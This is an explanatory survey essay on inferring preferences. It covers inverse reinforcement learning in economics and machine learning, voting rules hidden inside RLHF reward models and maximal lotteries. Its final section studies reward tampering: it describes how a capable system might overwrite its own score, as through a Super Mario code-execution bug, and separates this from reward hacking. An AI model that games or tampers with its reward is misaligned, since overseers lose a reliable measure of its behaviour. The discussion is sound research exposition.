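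The fields also infer rewards for different purposes. Economists mainly want to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. For example, Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They calculated that if Denmark taxed cars less and petrol more, most citizens would be better off, tax revenue would rise and pollution would fall. Machine learning researchers mainly want a system that behaves well. Researchers working on Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and used it to recommend routes. Rawat and Rust report that this improved route quality by 16–24%, and believe it is the largest published application of this approach.

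Economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences for different purposes, which have shaped their algorithms. Both search over rewards in an outer loop and solve the person's decision problem in an inner one. Economists have usually solved the inner problem exactly, which gives reliable standard errors but becomes impractical when there are many states. Machine learning researchers approximate the solution with neural networks and random samples, which can handle far larger problems but usually gives weaker statistical guarantees.

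### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Even unlimited data on the person's behaviour would not determine their reward. Economists call this a failure of identification. The choice probabilities show that Q is 0.8 higher for servicing than for skipping, but not how much of that difference is immediate reward and how much comes from having a better bus next month.

The table gives three rewards that fit the behaviour. A reluctant person wants a good bus but dislikes servicing it. A keen person enjoys servicing the bus and doesn't care whether it is good. An easygoing person wants a good bus and doesn't mind servicing it.

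| Person | Good bus: service / skip | Worn bus: service / skip | Services now | Services if parts are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 1 / 2 | −1 / 0 | 69% | 27% |
| Keen | 0.8 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Easygoing | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0 / 0 | 69% | 50% |

For the reluctant person, a good bus is worth 2 more than a worn one. Servicing therefore takes away 1 now and adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 next month, a net gain of 0.8. The other two people have the same net gain for different reasons.

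The last column shows the case where the spare parts are faulty, so the bus will be worn next month whether or not anyone services it. The reluctant person then has only the cost of servicing to consider and does it far less often. The keen person services the bus as often as before, and the easygoing person has no reason to prefer either choice. An observer who picked the wrong reward would have predicted behaviour perfectly until the parts failed.

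In general, if a reward r fits the behaviour, so does r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′)] − h(s), where h assigns any number to each state. This change lowers the Q of every action in state s by h(s), so the gaps between actions stay the same and so does the behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that no other rewards fit. With the reluctant person's reward as r, setting h to 2 for a good bus and 0 for a worn one gives the keen person's reward, and setting it to 1.11 and 0 gives the easygoing person's. The reward has four numbers here and behaviour supplies only two, one probability for each state, which leaves two free. One of these is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour, but the other distinguishes the three people.

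Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability reproduces any behaviour perfectly. For the bus, this gives −0.37 for servicing and −1.17 for skipping, which are the keen person's rewards minus a constant. With rewards set this way, every state has a value of zero, so future states don't affect the choice of action. The model therefore makes the mistake Lucas warned against and predicts the same behaviour however the consequences of actions change.

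A 1999 result by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell seems to conflict with this. They wanted to speed up training by giving a system extra rewards for progress, and asked which extra rewards would leave the best behaviour unchanged. They found that rewards of the form β × h(s′) − h(s), now called potential-based shaping, do this in every environment. However, their bonus depends on the state the system actually reaches. In the bus example, the bonus for reaching a good bus would disappear when the parts failed, whereas the keen person's reward keeps crediting servicing with the result it used to have, even after servicing stops working.

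### Ways to choose among them

Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Machine learning researchers call that action an anchor action. It is often doing nothing, with an assumed reward of zero. Geng and colleagues use this anchor to study airlines deciding whether to enter a market, and an airline that stays out presumably earns nothing there. But Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous". If an observer assumes that skipping a service is worth zero whatever the condition of the bus, the only reward that fits the behaviour is the keen person's. But the person may be reluctant, because a good bus is worth something even in months when nobody services it. The observer will then wrongly predict that they will keep servicing the bus when the parts fail.

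In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine assumed that rewards depend only on the state, in order to recover rewards that would carry over to new environments. They trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A system trained with an earlier method failed completely, while theirs learned a new way to crawl. Their guarantee also requires the outcome of each action to be certain. Cao and colleagues say the original conditions were not precise enough and supply exact ones. In the bus example, assuming that rewards depend only on the state favours the easygoing person, because it rules out any cost of servicing.

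Watching the same person in a second environment requires less guesswork. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments that differ in the right way are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Here, it would be enough to see the person's behaviour after the parts fail, or to watch someone with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. This second person would service the bus 50% of the time if reluctant, 69% if keen and 61% if easygoing. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from this result and treats the two observations as coming from two experts with a common reward.

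A change can satisfy the theorem but be too small to be of much practical use. If servicing became 10% less reliable, the reluctant person would do it 65% of the time instead of 69%. Telling these rates apart with any confidence would take several hundred months of records. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when two environments are too similar, errors in estimating behaviour can become large errors in the inferred reward.

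Some questions can be answered without knowing the true reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that every reward consistent with the observed behaviour gives the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the environment stays the same. If the bus starts out good, always servicing it is worth 8 more to all three people than never servicing it. Faulty parts change the environment, and the difference becomes −10 for the reluctant person, 8 for the keen one and 0 for the easygoing one.

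### Who proved what, and whom they cited

The economists' results on identification came first. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that choice probabilities reveal differences in value between actions. Rawat and Rust credit the finding that behaviour can't identify rewards without further assumptions to Hotz and Miller, Rust (1994), Ng and colleagues (1999), and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Unlike the others, the 1999 paper was about designing rewards rather than inferring them.

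In 2021, Cao and colleagues described all the rewards that fit. In this model, their description follows quickly from the older result about anchor actions, which Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar. If fixing one action's reward in each state leaves exactly one reward that fits, the full set must have one free number per state. Cao and colleagues use the value of each state as that number instead of the anchor's reward, but solving a set of linear equations converts one into the other. Rawat and Rust credit Cao and colleagues with the theorem about two environments, which goes further than the anchor-action result. Within machine learning, Kareem Amin and colleagues had already shown in 2016 and 2017 how to recover rewards from several well-chosen environments. A group led by Kuno Kim published a closely related analysis just after Cao and colleagues released theirs.

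Cao and colleagues do cite economists, crediting Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 work on inferring utility and Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of labour demand. They also use the Lucas critique to explain why finding some reward that fits isn't enough. But they don't mention Rust, Hotz and Miller, or Magnac and Thesmar in their introduction or literature review. Rawat and Rust describe the origins of the two fields as independent, and Ziebart's 2010 derivation starts from the physicist Edwin Jaynes's 1957 principle that when several probability distributions fit what is known, one should choose the one with the most entropy.

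The clearest duplication is more recent. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues wanted to model drivers in Fortaleza, Brazil, using 272 roadside sensors that recorded number plates. They objected that real drivers don't choose at random, and proposed that drivers act optimally on information the observer lacks. They added this information to the state, assumed it followed a Gumbel distribution, and derived the softmax rule and its Bellman equation. They presented the approach as new and named it random utility inverse reinforcement learning, but Rust had done the same in the 1980s.

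Rawat and Rust, who cite a 2024 version of the paper, note that it rediscovered the economists' approach. Rust has an obvious interest in saying so, but the paper's bibliography supports the claim. It lists work by Daniel McFadden, whose model of one-off choices Rust had extended to repeated ones, and a textbook on discrete choice by Kenneth Train, but nothing by Rust or by Hotz and Miller. So the Brazilian team knew the economics of single choices and rebuilt the dynamic version themselves. Their application was still useful. Using only distance and travel time, the model correctly predicted a driver's next sensor 70% of the time, compared with 59% for choosing the sensor that was quickest to reach. A table of how often drivers had gone from each sensor to every other was right 74% of the time, but needed tens of thousands of numbers instead of two.

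### Methods that crossed over

By then machine learning researchers had borrowed from the economists. Rust's method solves the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward. Hotz and Miller's shortcut is to estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data and use them to work out the values. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this means solving a few sets of linear equations once, at the start. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) brought the method into machine learning 24 years after Hotz and Miller published it. On standard tests it was up to five times as fast as the maximum entropy method and recovered rewards of the same quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) also cites Hotz and Miller.

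Geng and colleagues took the anchor action from economics, crediting Hotz and Miller as well as later work by Patrick Bajari and colleagues. They combined it with neural networks and proved that their method recovers the true reward if the anchor is right and the effects of actions are known. Unlike Fu and colleagues' method, theirs allows outcomes to be uncertain and rewards to depend on actions, as they must if actions have costs.

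Economists have also borrowed from machine learning. Their methods usually require estimating how likely each state is to follow each action, which is difficult when a state has many features. Temporal-difference learning, which includes Q-learning, avoids this by learning from what actually happened next. In 2025, Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt published a method that combines it with Hotz and Miller's shortcut. They acknowledge that their method uses data less efficiently than Rust's when the economist has the right model of how states change, but they expect it to do better as that model becomes more complicated.

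Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) used ideas from both fields to study people who read fiction in instalments. They took Fu and colleagues' method, which can process the text of the chapters, and replaced its assumption about rewards with the assumption that a reader who stops reading gets nothing more from the story. Their results suggested that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging chapters and giving weaker ones away.

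Methods of this kind still require information about how an environment will change to predict behaviour in a new one. They also assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions. If readers overestimated how good the next chapter would be, these methods would attribute the effect of that error on their behaviour to their tastes.

### Mistakes, beliefs and charity

The methods so far also assume a particular way that people turn preferences into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, drops this assumption. It treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward and a planner (any procedure that turns rewards into behaviour). For every reward there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

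Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest combination, as scientists do with other theories, doesn't solve the problem. This is because some absurd combinations are almost as simple as any combination can be. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they did. In another, they have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. In a third, they want the opposite of what they seem to want and are as bad as possible at getting it. A realistic account of human biases would probably be much more complicated than any of these, although that isn't part of the proof.

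Cao and colleagues' remedy of watching people in more environments can't rule out the third combination, in which each of the reluctant person's rewards has the opposite sign and the person plans as if to make the total as low as possible. This person would still service the bus 69% of the time now and 27% of the time with faulty parts, because the two reversals cancel out in every environment. This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the observer already knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that they can't get these from observation alone.

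Philosophers had reached a similar view by thinking about language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker whose language and beliefs were both unknown. Which sentences a speaker accepts depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, so an interpreter has to work out the two together. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right. In a 1974 paper with the same title, David Lewis added desires, asking how a complete physical description of a person could determine what they believe, want and mean. His constraints included that the beliefs and desires should make the person's behaviour reasonable, and that they should be roughly those the person ought to have, given their experiences.

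Economists have a version of this problem. If the person still services the bus after the parts fail, they may enjoy servicing it, or they may not know about the parts. Rational expectations rules out the second explanation because it requires accurate beliefs. Its role is much the same as that of charity, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption. Economists can sometimes infer beliefs from known preferences instead. Axel Anderson, Rust and colleagues took it as known that professional tennis players want to win. They then inferred what servers believed about their chances with different serves, and attributed poor choices to mistaken beliefs.

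This parallel is only an analogy. Nobody has translated Davidson's or Lewis's account into the economists' model and shown that the two have the same solutions. Economists and philosophers also treat charity differently. An economist can test rational expectations and give up the assumption, as in the tennis study. Davidson thought charity was not optional, because an interpreter would have no reason to think that someone who seemed wrong about nearly everything had beliefs at all. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives the philosophers some support by proving that observers need an assumption of this general kind, but it doesn't show that the assumption has to be charity.

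Davidson thought several interpretations might fit equally well, and compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The comparison fits some of the freedom in the economists' model, where adding a constant to every reward, or changing the unit for rewards and shocks together, makes no difference. It doesn't fit the choice between the reluctant and the keen person, because they behave differently once the parts fail.

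Some economists who accept that people make mistakes try to judge welfare without inferring preferences. In Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's approach (2009), one option is better for a person than another if they never choose the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. This works when choices are consistent, but it can't rank servicing and skipping for someone who sometimes does each. Under the softmax rule, every action has some chance of being chosen, so if each month counts as the same choice, the approach never ranks anything. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices that the person made while misinformed, but deciding which ones to discard requires evidence beyond the choices. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, although neither result follows from the other.

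## Combining the preferences of many people

The person with the bus sometimes chose differently in the same situation. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they apply the same softmax rule to comparisons from many people, who may choose differently because they disagree. Each person picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers use the pooled choices to train a reward model that gives each response a single score.

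Pooling people's preferences averages out their mistakes if they all want the same thing. If they want different things, a single score has to favour some of them over others. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, covers this second case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the theory implies for language models.

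### The voting rule inside a reward model

Statisticians call the softmax rule for two options the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y, then under this model people prefer y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Developers choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

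Suppose 51% of people rank response A over B over C, and the other 49% rank B over C over A. If developers collect the same large number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. Training then pushes the language model towards B, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
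|---|---|---|
| A with B | 51% | 33% |
| A with C | 51% | 69% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model gets every pair's win rate wrong but every response's average win rate right. A wins 51% of its comparisons in both columns, B wins 74.5% and C wins 24.5%. A response's average win rate is its Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed in the 18th century that elections be decided by such scores. The fitted scores always rank responses by Borda score, and the proof takes three steps.

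1. As r(y) rises, the error of the fit changes at a rate proportional to the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z) over the other responses z, where P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z.
2. At the best fit this rate is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for y equals the observed one, which is the Borda score.
3. Against a fixed set of opponents, a response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate. All the responses face the same set if each also counts as its own opponent, which adds half a win to every total. So the response with the higher score must have the higher Borda score.

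The proof assumes that every response has its own freely adjustable score and that there are enough comparisons to show what share of people prefer one response to another. It doesn't assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Developers who think the fit measures quality are therefore ranking responses by Borda count, even if they don't intend to.

There is a case for B winning, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 49% of people rank A last. Borda's rule tends to choose such compromises, and its critics complain that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. But developers may not realise they have chosen to favour compromises, and small technical decisions can reverse that choice. Many developers first replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat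 by majority (the Copeland rule), so A comes first. A also comes first if C makes up less than 2% of the responses that people see, because B's lead comes from beating C.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. In 2009, Lowell Anderson and colleagues published the theorem in nearly its present form in a social choice theory journal. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated it for human feedback in 2024, and later machine learning papers tend to credit them.

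### Lotteries over responses

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote, and sometimes there isn't one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people choosing a colour. Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red, so each colour loses to another.

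Germain Kreweras proposed a solution in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Imagine a game in which two players each name a colour, and the player whose colour more people prefer wins the difference in votes. A player who always names red loses to one who names green, and each of the other colours can also be beaten. A player who names each colour a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. These probabilities are called a maximal lottery.

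Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery that picks each response y with probability p(y) is maximal if Σ p(y) × M(y, z) is at least zero for every response z. John von Neumann's 1928 theorem about two-player games guarantees that such a lottery exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

Munos, Valko and colleagues applied this approach to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer each. They then look for the policy (the probabilities with which the language model gives each response) that does best against its strongest opponent. In one of their examples, 30% of people prefer blue to red, 35% prefer red to green, and 35% prefer green to blue. Each group chooses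 at random in the other comparisons. Nash learning picks red and blue 35% of the time each and green 30% of the time. A reward model scores red slightly higher than the others, so training on its scores produces only red unless there is a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the group that prefers blue to red grew to just over a third, training would produce only blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution to Nash learning is a maximal lottery if people with no preference choose at random. M(y, z) is then twice the probability that y beats z, minus one, and doubling a game's payoffs or subtracting a constant from them doesn't change the best strategy. The proof doesn't cover Nash learning with a penalty on drift, because the penalty changes the game.

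The two voting rules are also related through training. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can find the solution by playing against itself. It generates several responses and gives each a reward equal to the share of the others it beats, which is a Borda score measured against the system's current output. Suppose the system starts by giving A, B and C equally often. B has the highest reward, so the system gives B more often and C less. Once C falls below 2% of responses, A has the highest reward, and the system moves to A. A reward model fitted once to the original comparisons would have kept favouring B.

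Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on a small language model that had to name a favourite colour. When three of five simulated people ranked blue first, conventional training produced red, the Borda winner, while self-play produced blue. When preferences formed a cycle, conventional training settled on green, and self-play gave each colour about a third of the time. These results confirm the theory for a choice among three words. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used another language model as the judge. Their best version beat a conventionally trained model about 60% of the time, but some versions lost to it. They warn that the comparison isn't a fair test because the methods relied on different learned models.

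Cycles seem to arise in practice. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) compared methods of ranking web pages, using simulated users and real search data. The more methods it compared, the less often one of them beat all the others. Still, in over a million cases, no lottery needed more than five methods, and the vast majority needed one or three.

A lottery reflects disagreement only when the disagreement forms a cycle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of people prefer one of two responses, Nash learning always gives that response, as a reward model does. In the example with A, B and C, the lottery always gives 49% of people the response they rank last.

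One alternative is to pick a person at random and give their favourite, so that A appears 51% of the time and B 49%. But we can't tell from comparisons of pairs how many people have each favourite. If half of people rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, but then nobody's favourite is A. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy that is roughly proportional to them.

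### Who credited the earlier work

Kreweras's paper appeared in the proceedings of two summer seminars, which may be one reason people kept reinventing the idea. Halpern and colleagues note that it reappeared even in research on voting, under the name "game theory method". Dudík and colleagues called it the von Neumann winner and presented it as new. They did not cite Kreweras or Fishburn, though they discussed the Borda and Copeland rules from social choice theory.

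According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to apply the idea to learning from human feedback, earlier that year. Munos and colleagues cited Wang and colleagues, but not Kreweras, Fishburn or Dudík. They might have been able to learn of that older work from Marc Lanctot, a previous co-author of Munos. Lanctot was using maximal lotteries to evaluate AI systems in 2023, and later co-wrote the paper that proved the connection.

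Swamy and colleagues filled the gap in the citations in January 2024, a month after Munos and colleagues released their paper. They credited Kreweras, Fishburn and Dudík and used the name "Minimax Winner". Maura-Rivero and colleagues published their proof a year later.

Swamy and colleagues knew the literature but still confused its names. They describe reward models as "akin to computing Copeland Winners", but their formula for the Copeland winner adds up the margins of victory. This matches the Copeland rule if every vote is unanimous or tied. Otherwise it gives the Borda ranking. With three options, A, B and C, the formula can pick B when the Copeland winner is A.

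### Near-copies and irrelevant alternatives

Everyone in the example ranks B and C next to each other, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A would beat B by 51% to 49%, but adding C makes B the Borda winner. Voting theorists call an option like C a clone and have long known that Borda's rule is sensitive to clones. Dudík and colleagues pointed this out to machine learning researchers in 2015. The problem is more serious for language models than for elections, because a model can produce any number of paraphrases of one answer.

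Adding exact copies of a response can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes, because it changes how often each response appears. If developers add 48 exact copies of A or B to the three original responses, C falls below 2% of the total and A overtakes B.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a near-copy of a response then changes the other scores very little. Developers still have to decide how to measure the distance between responses, and two answers can have nearly the same wording but differ in one important word.

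Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies but can be very sensitive to near-copies. Suppose A beats B by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery always picks A. Now add a near-copy of A that beats A but loses to B, each by that same margin. The three responses form a cycle, so the lottery picks each a third of the time. B's probability has risen from zero to a third because of differences that hardly anyone would notice.

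Independence of clones is a special case of a broader condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Kenneth Arrow's version, the collective ranking of A and B may depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy this condition, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator. In 2020 Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of these conditions. Their theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's because it allows lotteries as outcomes and restricts how people rank them.

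Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas Wanqiao Xu and colleagues (2023) say that RLHF satisfies it. Both are right because they use the name for different conditions, which is a case of jingle. Xu and colleagues use a condition from the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which adding an option leaves the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two others unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this, and the assumption can be wrong. If half of people choose "dog" and half "cat", adding the synonym "feline" should take choices only from "cat", but under Luce's condition each word would get a third. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after an example in which the condition falsely implies that repainting some buses would draw commuters out of their cars.

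### What comparisons leave out

A comparison shows which response a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose each person values each response between 0 and 1, and prefers y to z with probability σ(η × (value of y − value of z)), where a larger η means more consistent choices. Suppose also that η is 10, that 95.3% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and that the other 4.7% value A at 0 and B at 1. The large group chooses A only 52.5% of the time because its members hardly care, while the small group almost always chooses B. A wins 50.03% of the comparisons overall, so both a reward model and Nash learning would pick A, although B is worth about five times as much on average.

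Social choice theorists call the largest possible ratio of this kind the distortion of a rule. Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved for large η. If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning achieves this bound, while the worst-case distortion of a reward model is at least about η and may grow as fast as η². This is a good argument for Nash learning in the worst case, but weak evidence about typical cases.

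The bounds get worse as people become more consistent, because inconsistent choices are evidence of a weak preference. In the example, the 95.3% chose A barely more than half the time, which is the only sign in the data that they were nearly indifferent. If they had always chosen A, their choices could have come from people who cared a great deal.

The bounds also assume that everyone's values fit on one scale from 0 to 1, where a value of 1 means the same for each person. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about whether such comparisons between people make sense. Claims about lost welfare depend on these comparisons, although Borda's rule and maximal lotteries can be applied without them.

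Asking each person more than one question would help distinguish indifference from disagreement. If people split evenly over every pair of responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly favour each side, and one comparison per person can't show which. If each person compared the same pair twice, indifferent people would often change their answer and people with strong preferences wouldn't. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each is. A developer could then choose a response that everyone finds acceptable over one that half of people love and half hate. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

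### From the vote to the trained model

Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that, as a result, these models can break even the rule that if everyone prefers one response to another, it should score higher.

Suppose 75% of people want more detail and 25% want less. Everyone also likes politeness, but cares only a tenth as much about a unit of it as about a unit of detail. The reward model gives each response a fixed number of points per unit of detail and of politeness. People compare every pair of the four responses below equally often, and always choose the one they like better.

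| Response | Detail | Politeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Short and polite | 1 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Long and very polite | 10 | 10 | 1.65 |

Everyone prefers the short polite response to the short one, but it gets a lower score. The best fit adds 0.79 points for each unit of detail and subtracts 0.62 for each unit of politeness. The long and short responses are each preferred to the bare one by 75% of people, so they should have similar scores. But the long response has ten times as much detail, and penalising politeness brings its score down. The unanimous comparison has little influence because the two responses differ so slightly.

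Training can then exaggerate the result of the vote. If training penalizes the model for drifting from the original, the ideal trained model gives each response with probability proportional to its original probability times eᵃʳ, where r is the response's score and a is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C equally often. With a = 1, the trained model gives B 58% of the time, A 29% and C 13%, while with a = 10 it gives B 99.9% of the time. The strength of the penalty therefore affects how often the 51% who prefer A see it, even though the votes are the same.

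Elections have a fixed list of candidates, and voters can rank all of them. A language model can give far more responses than anyone could compare, so developers have to extrapolate from a small sample to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part. The theorems about voting rules don't guarantee that this will work. Preference models have the same problem, although Munos and colleagues argue that they depend less on which responses people compared. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predicted preference between responses A and B is the same however often response C appears in the data.

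### Whether preferences are the right input

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues object to aligning AI with preferences. They argue that preferences leave out the meaning of the values behind them, that some values can't be placed on a common scale, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable. They propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, and that the system should follow those instead. For example, students might prefer a tutor who praises everything they write, but a tutor's job includes telling them about mistakes.

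One reply is that developers could instead ask people which response better meets the standards for a tutor, even if they would enjoy the other one more. This gets closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. But the theorem applies to comparisons of any kind, so if people disagree about what the standards require, a reward model fitted to their judgements will still rank responses by Borda score.

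Agreeing on general principles first doesn't avoid the problem either. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI system itself comes from combining people's preferences about principles, and that someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. Philosophers who study judgement aggregation have found another difficulty. Suppose three people agree that an assistant should answer a question about drug doses if and only if the answer is useful to patients and hard to misuse.

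| Person | Useful? | Hard to misuse? | Should it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem, with a theorem similar in spirit to Arrow's. Negotiation might do better than a vote, because people can hear each other's reasons and change their minds. But if they don't agree, they will need a rule for deciding.

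The objection about common scales is partly an objection to reward models specifically. Suppose people find an honest response and a kind one so different that they split evenly between them. They also split evenly between the kind response and a slightly improved version of the honest one, although everyone prefers the improved version to the original. No set of scores can represent this, because the kind response would need the same score as both honest ones. The fitted scores put the improved honest response above the kind one, a ranking that people's comparisons of the two don't support. A preference model can represent all three results, and a maximal lottery may pick either the kind response or the improved honest one, but never the original.

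Changing the voting rule does nothing about unacceptable preferences. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both count a comparison made out of prejudice the same as any other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who defend maximal lotteries, leave open what it means to say that a person prefers one response to another, and whether showing people pairs of sentences is a good way to find out. Someone has to decide which judgements should count before applying either rule, and that decision can't be derived from a theorem about combining judgements.

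## Tampering with the reward signal

However developers combine people's judgements, a program computes the score, and a capable enough system might change that program instead of earning a high score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which the philosophy journal *Synthese* published in 2021. They define it as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes merely exploiting a reward that designers chose badly.

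CoastRunners counted the boat's points correctly, so the boat didn't tamper with its reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a system that found the bug could set its own score. A better scoring rule could have fixed the boat's behaviour, but no scoring rule would fix the Mario problem, because the system could overwrite the score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) likewise concludes that ordinary reward hacking calls for better-specified rewards, while tampering, also called wireheading, calls for systems that can't control their own reward signal.

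Company managers have the same two options. They can raise reported earnings by cutting investment that would have paid off later, or by misreporting. Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022) estimated a model in which managers can do both. They found that regulation strict enough to end misreporting would push managers to distort real investment, although the best level of regulation would still be stricter than the current level.

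### Electrodes, experience machines and delusion boxes

The word "wireheading" refers to wires in the brain. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes a rat that had an electrode in its brain and was free to move around an open space. Olds pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current, and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954) then reported experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains, and compared how much the rats pressed it with the current on and with it off. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought stimulation at 36 of the points and avoided it at 11. Everitt and colleagues add that rats in such experiments forgot to eat and sleep.

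The rats didn't tamper in the full sense, because the researchers installed the electrode and the lever. The experiments show that an animal learning by trial and error will pursue a reward signal even without the food or other things that normally accompany it, but not that the animal will look for a way to separate the signal from those things.

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether we should want such a separation. He imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, without their remembering that they entered it. He was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation: most people would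 refuse to enter, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is valuable in itself.

Whether entering the experience machine counts as tampering depends on the true objective. It does if pleasure is only a sign that life is going well, because the machine produces the sign without the good life, but not if pleasure is all that matters. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning. Its standard mathematics doesn't mark any action as tampering, so someone has to say which part of the world is the reward function and what its designer was relying on.

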